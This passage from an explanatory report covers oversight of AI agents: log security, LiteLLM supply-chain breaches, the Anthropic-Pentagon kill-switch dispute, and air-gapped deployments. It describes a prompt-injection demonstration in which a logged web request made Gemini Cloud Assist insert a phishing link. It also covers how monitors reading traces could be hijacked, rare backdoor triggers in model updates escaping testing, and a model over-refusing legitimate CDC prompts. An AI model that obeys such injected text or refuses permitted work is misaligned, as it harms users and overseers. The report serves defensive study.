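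Users downloaded the malicious package about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was on PyPI. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use stolen accounts to run AI models at the owners' expense. They can also use the accounts to hide their identity, as the hacktivist in Anthropic's September report did with stolen keys. So a breach of a tool that companies use to monitor their AI traffic can lead to the kind of misuse that providers want to catch by storing prompts.

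Attackers didn't need malware to get into some gateways. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM installations that were reachable from the internet and found that 9.6% of them, nearly 290, accepted a default master key or required no login. Hundreds of installations also had a flaw that let an outsider open a session with an invented key. Another flaw, in the custom guardrails feature that lets operators write their own checks on AI traffic, allowed someone who had already logged in to run code with full control of the machine. In March, Dholakia and Jaff had written that, as far as they knew, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in.

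### Why deleting the logs is only half a fix

After incidents like these, an operator may want to delete its logs and drop its suppliers. DeepSeek could not have exposed chats it had never logged, and an attacker at Mixpanel could not have exported names OpenAI had never sent. But these companies also relied on logs to find out how much damage the attackers had done.

Mixpanel examined its records of logins, sessions and data exports. Comet reviewed its access logs, including those for every account the attacker had created, and concluded that the attacker had not reached its customers. LiteLLM shared user-contributed scripts that search a company's build logs for the malicious versions.

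Suppose the bank ran 400 automated software builds on 24 March. If it kept the logs, the script might show that six builds installed a malicious version, and the bank can replace the credentials those six could reach. If it deleted the logs to reduce its exposure, it has to treat all 400 builds as compromised. Replacing every credential takes longer and may interrupt payments, and it won't show whether a thief used the old credentials first or whose data the thief copied.

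Logs can also fail without anyone noticing. A fault in OpenAI's audit log, which records administrative changes for its business customers, left out some changes to API keys, users and projects. OpenAI warned that the gaps could hamper investigations. Someone reading such a log can't tell whether an entry is missing or no change was made. OpenAI has since added an alarm for unexpected drops in the number of events.

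Most of the records that investigators used in these cases contained no prompts. The investigators needed to know who had logged in, which file had left the system or which version a computer had installed. An operator can therefore keep records of this kind for a year and delete the full text of its agents' work after a few weeks. It should store the records where the systems they describe can't reach them, ideally in a tamper-evident log, which makes later changes or deletions detectable.

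This division works less well when the agent itself caused the harm, because investigators may need its recorded reasoning, as they did after the July break-ins by Anthropic's models. The operator might not suspect the agent until after the text is deleted, but it can reduce that risk by reviewing the text before then and saving anything suspicious.

The danger may remain even if the bank removes its gateway. Each development team would then need its own provider keys, which would probably end up on laptops and in settings files, and the bank would have no central place to cap spending or cut off a stolen key. Its developers may also still have LiteLLM on their machines as part of another program, as FutureSearch's engineer did.

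### Instructions hidden in logs

Text written by outsiders can be a problem even if an operator strips the secrets from its logs, locks the database and trusts its suppliers. Logs are full of such text, because a web server records the addresses that visitors request, and a login page may record whatever someone typed as a username.

In December 2021, a flaw that security researchers called Log4Shell caused a worldwide emergency. It was in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a huge number of Java programs. Log4j replaced certain placeholders in log messages with other information. One kind of placeholder made it contact another computer, and it could end up running code that it fetched from there. Log4j also looked for placeholders in text from outsiders, so an attacker could take over a vulnerable server by getting it to log a message that contained one.

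The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, first restricted the feature and then removed it from log messages. Users lost very little, because a logging tool can store text without interpreting it.

An AI system that reads logs to work out what went wrong has to interpret them. The language model receives both its instructions and the log entries as text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell them apart. If an entry contains a sentence that looks like an order, the model may follow it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read.

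Liv Matan, a researcher at the security company Tenable, demonstrated this in 2025 with Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's AI assistant for its cloud customers. The assistant could explain log entries. Matan sent a web request with hidden instructions to a test service, which logged the request. When a user asked Gemini to explain the entry, it followed the instructions and put a link to a phishing page in its answer. Matan did not need access to the customer's account, because a public web service logs requests from anyone.

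This was a researcher's test, and the user still had to click the link. But Matan warned that hidden instructions might also have made the assistant look up private details of the customer's cloud systems and put them into a link. After Tenable reported the flaw, Google stopped showing clickable links in log summaries and added other protections. The attacker needed the link to reach the user or the data, and an operator can remove it even if the model sometimes still obeys hidden instructions.

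The harm such an instruction can do depends on what the log reader is allowed to do. Suppose the bank has an agent read the previous night's failed logins every morning. If the agent can only write a summary, the attacker might trick it into leaving out their attempts, so the security team may relax. If it can also change firewall rules or reset passwords, it might let the attacker in.

The monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI want to do across requests could have the same weakness if a language model reads the traces. Agents copy web pages, emails and documents into their traces, so an attacker could hide instructions to the monitor in any of these. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sends the company only a category and a severity. This format is meant to protect privacy, but it should also limit the damage if the monitor follows an attacker's instructions, because the monitor could send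 OpenAI a wrong label but not stolen text.

### Defences for log pipelines

The best protection for a stored copy is to keep secrets out of it, but they often get in by accident. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that it could copy request headers, including API keys, into spending logs and OpenTelemetry traces when operators used a custom guardrail to make their AI traffic safer. Braintrust had a similar bug in its software for tracing agents built with Anthropic's tools, and it warned that upgrading stops new leaks but doesn't remove keys from old traces.

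An operator can have its software record only fields on an approved list, which is safer than recording everything and then searching for things that look like passwords. If a tool adds a new field, the software doesn't log it until someone approves it. But an investigator may later want a field that nobody thought to approve.

The software that hides secrets also needs testing. In August 2026, LiteLLM's developers began masking credentials in its records of failed requests. The masking step copied the records in a way that roughly doubled their size with every retry. In early September, when a customer's AI provider kept failing and a separate database became unreachable, the customer's gateways ran out of memory and repeatedly crashed.

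Short retention limits how long secrets that still get into traces stay there. If the bank deletes traces after 30 days, a key that an agent read on 1 March will be gone from them by the end of the month. The bank still has to revoke the key as soon as it notices the leak, as LiteLLM's experience with its master key shows.

An operator has less control over data held by a supplier, so it should send only what the supplier needs. An analytics company can identify users by random numbers, and a grading service can have its own API key with a low spending limit and access to one model. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR and used a substantial amount of credit. With a daily limit of $50, for example, such a theft could use at most $50 of credit a day until someone noticed. The contract should also require the supplier to keep export logs and report a breach quickly. OpenAI did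 not see what the attacker had taken from Mixpanel until 16 days after Mixpanel discovered the theft.

To guard against malicious updates, PyPI recommends that developers pin exact versions and a digital fingerprint of each file. It also suggests a cooldown, which stops a computer from installing anything published in, for example, the last three days. Attackers' versions of LiteLLM stayed up for less than three hours in March and about two hours in October, so even a one-day cooldown would have avoided both.

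Waiting to install new versions helps even if everyone waits, because security researchers scan new packages on PyPI without running them on their companies' servers, and the delay gives them time to look for malware. But waiting is risky when the update fixes a dangerous flaw, such as the ones Shriki found in LiteLLM. PyPI therefore advises developers to combine cooldowns with a scanner that lets urgent security fixes through. They should also pin the scanner, given what happened with Trivy.

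Pinning doesn't help if the attackers have tampered with the version an operator chose, so collectors should also have as few privileges as possible. A gateway needs its provider keys, but not the password to the payments database or permission to create new cloud accounts. It also needs to contact only a few outside addresses, and if the bank's firewall blocks the rest, malware that finds the keys may have trouble sending them out.

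For AI systems that read logs, the main defence is to separate reading from acting. The bank can give its log-reading agent no tools or internet access and limit it to fixed answers, such as "normal", "check" and "urgent". A different program, which never sees the raw log, can then open a ticket for staff. If the agent could lock accounts by itself, an attacker could write a log entry that makes it lock out the bank's own security team.

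## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

In the Mixpanel and LiteLLM break-ins, outsiders stole data or credentials. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, worried instead that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it couldn't, because it had no access to the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks and couldn't see what the military did with them. If so, Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the military was respecting the limits in its contract that the two sides had fallen out over.

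### The contract and the designation

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but not those two. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused.

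That day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. He relied on two laws. A 2010 law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person". Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued there as well as in California.

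### The fear of a shut-off during operations

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, also wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also feared "drift", in which the model gets worse as Anthropic introduces new data. In a declaration of 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation.

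The evidence for this came from two conversations. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir, a data company that hosts Claude on military networks. They identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a reason to worry that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it.

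The other conversation took place at a meeting in December 2025. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. A military would understandably dislike this, since an officer with ten minutes to decide doesn't want to wait for a software company to answer. But the call was about permission under a contract. If nobody answered, Claude would keep working, and the officer would have to choose between breaking the contract and forgoing the prohibited use.

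Anthropic could see little of how Claude was being used, which helps explain the question to Palantir. A provider with no view of a customer's use can learn about it only by asking someone or reading the news. The Pentagon then treated the question as a sign of danger.

### What Anthropic told the courts

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave most of the technical evidence. According to the summary of it by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it has no further part in running the model and cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. In the Washington case, Anthropic likewise said it had no back door or remote kill switch.

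The deployed model is also static. It does not change as people use it, which addresses concerns about drift, at least for a model already in service. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model and offer it as a replacement. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new model before approving it. Anthropic answers questions and requests during the tests but does not perform or supervise them.

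Anthropic also can't read the military's prompts. On the commercial version of Claude, safeguards check for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, which gives prompts a risk score but can't block anything or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic can't see the scores. The ban on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare was therefore, in the court's words, a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

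Newsday reports that Anthropic made the same argument in a 96-page filing in Washington on 22 April. Anthropic had an obvious motive to deny keeping a kill switch, but the Pentagon, which accused it of keeping one, was running the machines. The Pentagon and its contractors were well placed to find out whether Anthropic's staff had accounts on the Pentagon's systems or whether Claude regularly contacted an outside server. The government offered nothing in the California case to contradict Ramasamy's account.

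### From the running model to the next one

The government soon changed its argument. Michael's second declaration, dated 24 March, left out the shut-off and discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later told the California court that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They said the department was worried about "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would deliver a new version with unwanted behaviour built in. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said the government was worried that Anthropic would object to something the Pentagon was doing and "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

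Isolating the network stops outsiders from changing a model that is already running, but it doesn't remove anything Anthropic trained into the model beforehand. LiteLLM's users had a similar problem in October, when the malicious release carried a genuine signature.

The Pentagon relies on its own testing to catch a bad update, and testing catches frequent faults more reliably than rare ones. If a new version misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, testers who send it 10,000 realistic prompts have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But if it refuses one in 20 requests for help choosing targets, they will almost certainly notice after sending 200 such requests.

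The government mostly feared something like the second kind of fault. It expected Anthropic to stop Claude from doing particular military jobs. The Pentagon knows which jobs it wants done, so it can test them before installing anything. A saboteur who hid a rare trigger would be much harder to catch, but the government had little evidence that Anthropic would do this. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, noted that the government's record did not discuss why testing would be insufficient.

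Testing can't supply a better model, though. If the new version fails, the Pentagon can reject it and keep the old one, which falls further behind every month.

### Two rulings

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts and hacking, and that openly insisting on contract terms is neither. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She based this partly on the government's changing reasons and on an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

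Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, thought Lin had missed the practical problem. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument doesn't assume that Anthropic is a saboteur. It is weaker for a model that Anthropic can't access than for the next model, which Anthropic might not supply.

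At the May hearing, the D.C. Circuit judges focused on the next model, and one suggested setting aside the real-time kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today", so it hardly mattered which version the court considered. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

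On 25 September the court upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, responded to the kill-switch point that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority did not think Anthropic had bad motives, but held that the law doesn't require them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in this law refers to intentionally subversive and deceptive conduct, and that Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

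The majority is right that an army that builds its work around one company's model will need that company's next one. But this is true of every AI supplier, whether or not the network is isolated. On the majority's reading, a supplier that refuses a contract term and will keep training new models may count as a security risk no matter how little access it has. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk designation.

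The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling,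 in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### Seeing, stopping and withholding

When Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, the phrase covered three powers that different people held.

Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude on these networks. The Pentagon could, and contractors such as Palantir presumably could see some of that use because they ran the platforms.

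Stopping is the power to halt a model that is already running. Again, the Pentagon and its contractors had this power and Anthropic did not. The contractors had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so Anthropic could perhaps have accused one of them of a breach and demanded that it switch Claude off. But that would have been a legal demand, which the contractor could have refused or taken to the Pentagon.

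Anthropic could withhold Claude by refusing to provide the next version or by supplying one that behaved differently, although the Pentagon decided whether to install what it offered. The government could also push back. In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without its restrictions, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful while agencies phased Claude out.

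Michael's memo presented Anthropic as able to stop a running model, but the case that succeeded in Washington was about withholding or changing a future one. An operator worried about a shut-off can run the model where the provider can't reach it, while one worried about losing updates needs a second supplier or the right to keep using the old version.

Changing suppliers also takes time. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, says software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating". She also worries that staff who have learned to spot Claude's mistakes will miss the different ones a new model makes. A source close to Palantir says in the same article that swapping one model for another is simple. Anthropic had offered to help with the move, and in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026)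 it accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors.

### What Anthropic could not check

In June, Anthropic would tell its commercial customers that it needed to keep a month of their prompts to catch misuse of its newest models, but it had no prompts from Claude Gov. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because a thief with a stolen API key can't easily get onto a classified network and the military has its own security staff. Still, Anthropic's two prohibitions concerned what the customer itself might do, and only the customer had the records.

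The ban on autonomous weapons was probably the easier of the two to keep. Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Connecting it to a weapon would have taken engineering work that contractors would have noticed and might have mentioned.

The Pentagon used Claude to turn large amounts of unstructured data into readable intelligence. Surveillance would require no new equipment because the same process works on anybody's data. Suppose an intelligence unit loads the phone and travel records of 40,000 people and has Claude pick out 200 for a closer look. Anthropic's terms allowed this kind of analysis if the people are foreigners abroad, but may have prohibited it if they are Americans. The monitor might give the prompts a high risk score in both cases or in neither, and Anthropic would never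 see the score.

Even with access to the prompts, Anthropic might not have been able to tell whether the unit had broken the rule. A reviewer couldn't learn from a table of phone numbers whether their owners were citizens or what legal authority the unit had for collecting the numbers. The reviewer would have had to ask the unit, and would have needed clearance to hear the answer.

Anthropic could limit what Claude does without monitoring it by training the model to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals would still apply on the closed network. Something like this happened by accident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. But the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal that Anthropic had built in on purpose,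 which leaves a provider in Anthropic's position with a written promise it can't check.

### OpenAI's agreement with the same department

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal for classified work. It listed similar prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI argued that it could protect these limits better than its rivals. Urwin (2026), in *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here’s Why*, quotes its claim that other companies had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's court evidence partly supports this claim, since its limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract.

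Under OpenAI's alternative, the company provides the model only through the cloud, keeps "full discretion over our safety stack" (the safety software around the model), and has staff with security clearances "in the loop". Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language". In her view, offering only a cloud API ensures that nobody can build the models directly into weapons, sensors or other operational hardware.

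Mulligan's argument works best for a drone that has to operate without a connection, because it can't call a model in a data centre. It works less well for a weapon with a reliable link, because APIs are designed to let other software send requests and act on the replies. It offers little assurance about surveillance, which analysts would do in a data centre anyway. To guard against that, OpenAI would have to rely on its safety software and cleared staff, and they would have the same trouble as Anthropic's imagined reviewer in telling lawful foreign intelligence from a prohibited search.

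Amodei was much harsher, calling the safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to staff on the day of the announcement, which The Information later published. He was not neutral, since his company had just lost the contract to OpenAI. Scientific American reports that OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hurriedly added limits on surveillance after a backlash. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a petition asking their companies to take Anthropic's position.

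| Power | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how the military uses the model | The Pentagon and presumably its contractors; Anthropic can read neither prompts nor risk scores | The Pentagon; cleared OpenAI staff have some role, but it is unclear whether they can read prompts |
| Stopping a running model | The Pentagon and its contractors | The Pentagon; perhaps also OpenAI, if its safety software can block requests |
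| Withholding or changing the next version | Anthropic decides what to offer and the Pentagon whether to install it | OpenAI presumably decides what to offer, and it controls the safety software |

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company may have more of the control that Michael feared than Anthropic ever had. A company with full discretion over the safety software could tighten a filter and block requests it had previously allowed. This makes it hard to believe that the shut-off was the Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic, and it fits Lin's finding that the stated reasons were a pretext.

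One possible defence is that the government may control the cloud, with OpenAI's staff working under its supervision and needing approval for every change. Then the Pentagon would run little risk of a sudden block, but OpenAI would have less control than "full discretion" suggests. In the phrases it published, OpenAI doesn't say who approves changes to the filters or whether its staff could suspend service during an operation. Those two details largely determine whether the company can enforce its limits or only detect violations.

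Less is known about what Google could see or stop on a classified network. Urwin reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to lift their guardrails for government users on unclassified systems, while Claude was still the only model allowed on classified ones. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, so a classified agreement with Google would presumably include it. With that wording and no monitoring of its own, Google would have no contractual limit to enforce and no way to notice unlawful use.

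### What is left to the Pentagon and Congress

Where the provider can't monitor use, the military's own lawyers and inspectors, along with Congress, have to do the checking. They have access to records that no company can get. But their job is to check whether the military has obeyed the law, and Anthropic's limits went further than the law. Amodei argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. If a unit did something lawful that Anthropic's contract prohibited, a military inspector might read every prompt and find nothing to report.

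The Pentagon also had few people assigned to the work. Bot Mutiny cites an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report found that the department's council on responsible AI has no charter and held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025. In February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum, the Pentagon had filled three of its ten authorised responsible AI positions. Other offices, such as those that oversee intelligence, may do some of the same work, but these figures give little support for telling a provider it can leave the checking to the military.

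Congress depends heavily on what the Pentagon tells it. Before excluding a supplier under the 2010 law, the secretary must tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work. Lin found no such discussion in any of the six identical notices Hegseth sent. If the committees received so little about a public dispute with a well-known company, they are unlikely to hear much about how an intelligence unit uses a chatbot unless they ask.

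They could ask for the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor was already producing. An inspector with the right clearance could read the scores, pull the prompts behind the highest ones, and check who had asked for what and under which authority. The inspector could then tell Anthropic or a committee only whether the limits had been followed. Anthropic would have no connection to the network and no way to stop anything. The two sides would also have to define mass surveillance precisely enough for an inspector to apply the definition, and Michael and Amodei had failed to agree on contract language after three months of emails.

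## On-premise and air-gapped agents: what oversight remains

The Pentagon ran Claude on networks that Anthropic couldn't see into, and ordinary companies can now buy partial or complete separation of the same kind. Microsoft lets approved cloud customers opt out of having their prompts stored for abuse checks. Anthropic lets some customers run everything except the model on their own machines. Google supplies its Gemini models for networks with no outside connection. An operator can build something similar with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

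When the provider sees less of an agent's activity, the operator has to do more of the monitoring. Regulators, customers and accident victims then depend on records that the operator wrote, stored and could have edited. Well-established cryptographic methods can reveal such edits, but they help much less when events were never recorded or nobody read the records.

### Azure without stored prompts

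Microsoft's Azure cloud serves models from OpenAI and other developers. By default it keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and OpenAI can't read them, according to an answer on the support forum Microsoft Q&A (2025). Microsoft says in its privacy documentation that its software and staff analyse this text for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a customer is breaking the rules.

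Some operators don't want Microsoft's staff to read their data, and Microsoft acknowledges that others may have no right to share it with them. Both groups can apply for modified abuse monitoring. Once Microsoft approves an application, it stops storing the operator's prompts and replies for abuse detection, and its staff stop reviewing them.

Few small firms are likely to qualify. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme, and applicants must meet further requirements. The criteria may be stricter for some advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI have similarly attached extra conditions to their own advanced models.

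Microsoft's automatic filters still check each prompt and reply for harmful content in real time, and a customer needs a separate approval to turn them off. Anyone assessing a supplier should therefore ask which approvals it has, because a supplier with both has removed most of what Microsoft could use to notice misuse.

Under the modified arrangement, Microsoft still notifies customers of suspected abuse. It usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, and can suspend those who do neither. But it warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. As with OpenAI's design, the bank would have to clear up any false alarm itself.

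The customer can partly check whether Microsoft has turned the storage off. According to a forum answer from Microsoft, the customer's account then shows a property called ContentLogging with the value "false". This is still Microsoft's report about its own system, and it covers only the abuse-monitoring store. Features that remember a conversation or process uploaded batches keep data for other purposes, and agents use conversation memory heavily.

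### Agents at home, model in the cloud

Anthropic's Managed Agents service supplies the software around an agent: the program that calls the model, the sandbox (an isolated environment where the agent's commands run), the credentials and the session history. Anthropic ran all of it until May 2026, when it began letting customers run the sandboxes themselves (*New in Claude Managed Agents*).

In that version, according to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, a program on the customer's machine collects jobs from a queue at Anthropic, runs each command locally and sends back the result. A file's contents go to Anthropic only when the agent reads the file. Anthropic still stores the transcripts, so it has a good record of the agent's requests and the results, but it can't inspect the machine. Anthropic's *Security model* warns that the company could not detect malicious code slipped into the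 customer's sandbox image. The company can notice unusual use of a key but can't tell whether the key was stolen.

A "self-hosted" agent can still send session content to its vendor. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* announced a public beta in which the coding agent works inside the customer's network. Anthropic receives the session content even when the customer has Amazon or Google serve the model, so the feature doesn't suit an operator who wants to keep its text away from Anthropic. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) can't use it.

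On 12 November, Anthropic introduced a private beta of Claude Managed Agents that moved the records to the customer. The customer runs the server, its database and the machines where the agent works, and keeps the credentials and session history (Anthropic, *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs, according to Cornelißen's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026).

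The model stays outside, however, so every call still sends the conversation to a provider the customer chooses. The provider can be Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the customer can route calls through its own gateway or connect directly.

Suppose the bank uses this set-up for an agent that repairs failed software builds overnight. The agent runs an existing clean-up script, which deletes 300 files and prints only "done". The bank's session log contains the command and the word "done". Anthropic receives the same two things if the bank calls it directly, and presumably neither if the bank goes through Amazon. Finding out which files were deleted requires the machine's own records, which only the bank has.

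Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, studied the documentation but did not run the software. According to the paper, when the customer calls Anthropic directly, every request carries IDs for the session, the agent and the environment, and no setting turns these off. The IDs contain no names or text, but each encodes when the server created it. Anthropic can use them to attribute usage, and they would also help an investigator see which requests belong to one agent's run.

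If one of Anthropic's safety classifiers declines a request, a different and possibly weaker Claude model may answer instead. The switch happens without notice and is visible only when someone reads the session back, so an engineer investigating a strange decision could spend a day testing the wrong model. The operator can turn this substitution off.

ZDR is simpler in this version because the customer holds the transcripts and its ZDR agreement covers the model calls. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* limits this to "Legacy ZDR", presumably the arrangement that predates the company's newer safeguards for large customers. A bank that wants to run the latest models this way should ask which kind of ZDR it has.

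Oversight of the agents themselves passes to the operator. Cornelißen lists jobs that Anthropic used to do on the hosted service, including installing updates and spotting unusual use. The operator has good data for this oversight, because the service logs every tool call and its result and can export the log to the security team's existing tools (Pogorelec, 2026, *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*). The operator can also restrict the agent to a list of approved hosts. For the build-repair agent, Anthropic suggests the list might contain only the code host and the package registry. But the operator has to enforce the list in its own firewall, and someone has to decide which log entries should trigger an urgent alert.

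Somebody also has to decide when to delete the history. Vonk notes that the server never removes a session because of its age, so a bank that runs agents for three years without a deletion rule will have three years of traces. The bank would have moved the store from Anthropic's premises to its own and made it larger.

Anthropic seems to have kept one means of control through the contract. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report by The New Stack that customers get eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. Such a term would make sense for a company that can't patch the server itself. If a warning arrived at six in the evening, as an operator's staff were leaving, the operator would have until two in the morning to respond.

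### Models inside a closed network

Google announced in April 2025 that it would bring Gemini to Google Distributed Cloud, which runs cloud services on a customer's premises. Shirodkar (2025), the Google executive in charge of the product, described installations of one server to hundreds of racks. The air-gapped version became generally available that August (SiliconANGLE, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*, 2025). Early adopters of Gemini on the platform included several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI (SC Media, *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*).

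Google also sells a "connected" version, which a buyer could easily confuse with the air-gapped one. In its current documentation, Google describes the connected version as dedicated hardware that Google manages, linked to the customer's local network. Both versions keep the model in the customer's building, but only the air-gapped one has no outside connection.

An air gap stops Google from reading prompts over the internet, but it doesn't determine who works on the machines. Shirodkar called the platform "fully managed", so the people who maintain them may not be the customer's own employees. An operator should find out who these people are, what they can read and whether their own actions are logged.

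Once an operator has downloaded an open-weight model, it no longer needs a supplier, and the developer may never learn that the operator is using the model. The operator can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and there is no account for an outsider to suspend. If researchers later discover that the model leaks passwords under certain conditions, the developer has no list of users to warn.

A closed network removes much of the disclosure risk, the usual routes for remote entry and any outsider's ability to switch the agent off. It also prevents anyone from noticing a problem remotely. If an agent on such a network wrongly marks 400 people as security risks, those people have no contract with the model's developer and don't know that an agent was involved.

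| Set-up | Prompts and replies | The agent's actions | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure with default monitoring | Operator; Microsoft's software and, on review, its staff | Operator; Microsoft sees what the requests contain | Operator; Microsoft, using up to 30 days of stored text |
| Azure with modified abuse monitoring | Operator; Microsoft's software as each request passes | Operator; Microsoft's software sees what the requests contain | Operator; Microsoft, from automatic signals only |
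| Self-hosted Managed Agents calling Anthropic directly | Operator; Anthropic receives the whole conversation and keeps it for as long as the agreement allows | Operator, in its own log; Anthropic sees tool calls and the results that go back to the model | Operator; Anthropic may spot misuse in the requests but can't open the server or its logs |
| Gemini or an open-weight model on a closed network | Operator and anyone it employs to run the site | The same people | The same people; outsiders learn what someone chooses to report |

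### What Microsoft found out without reading the files

A provider that can't or won't read its customer's content still has some information about that customer. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported claims that the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service forbid that use. Microsoft opened a review on 15 August and announced on 25 September that it had disabled certain services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense.

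The case concerned cloud storage and AI services in general, so it isn't evidence about agents in particular. But as with Anthropic at the Pentagon, the customer held the evidence of whether it was following the provider's rule about use.

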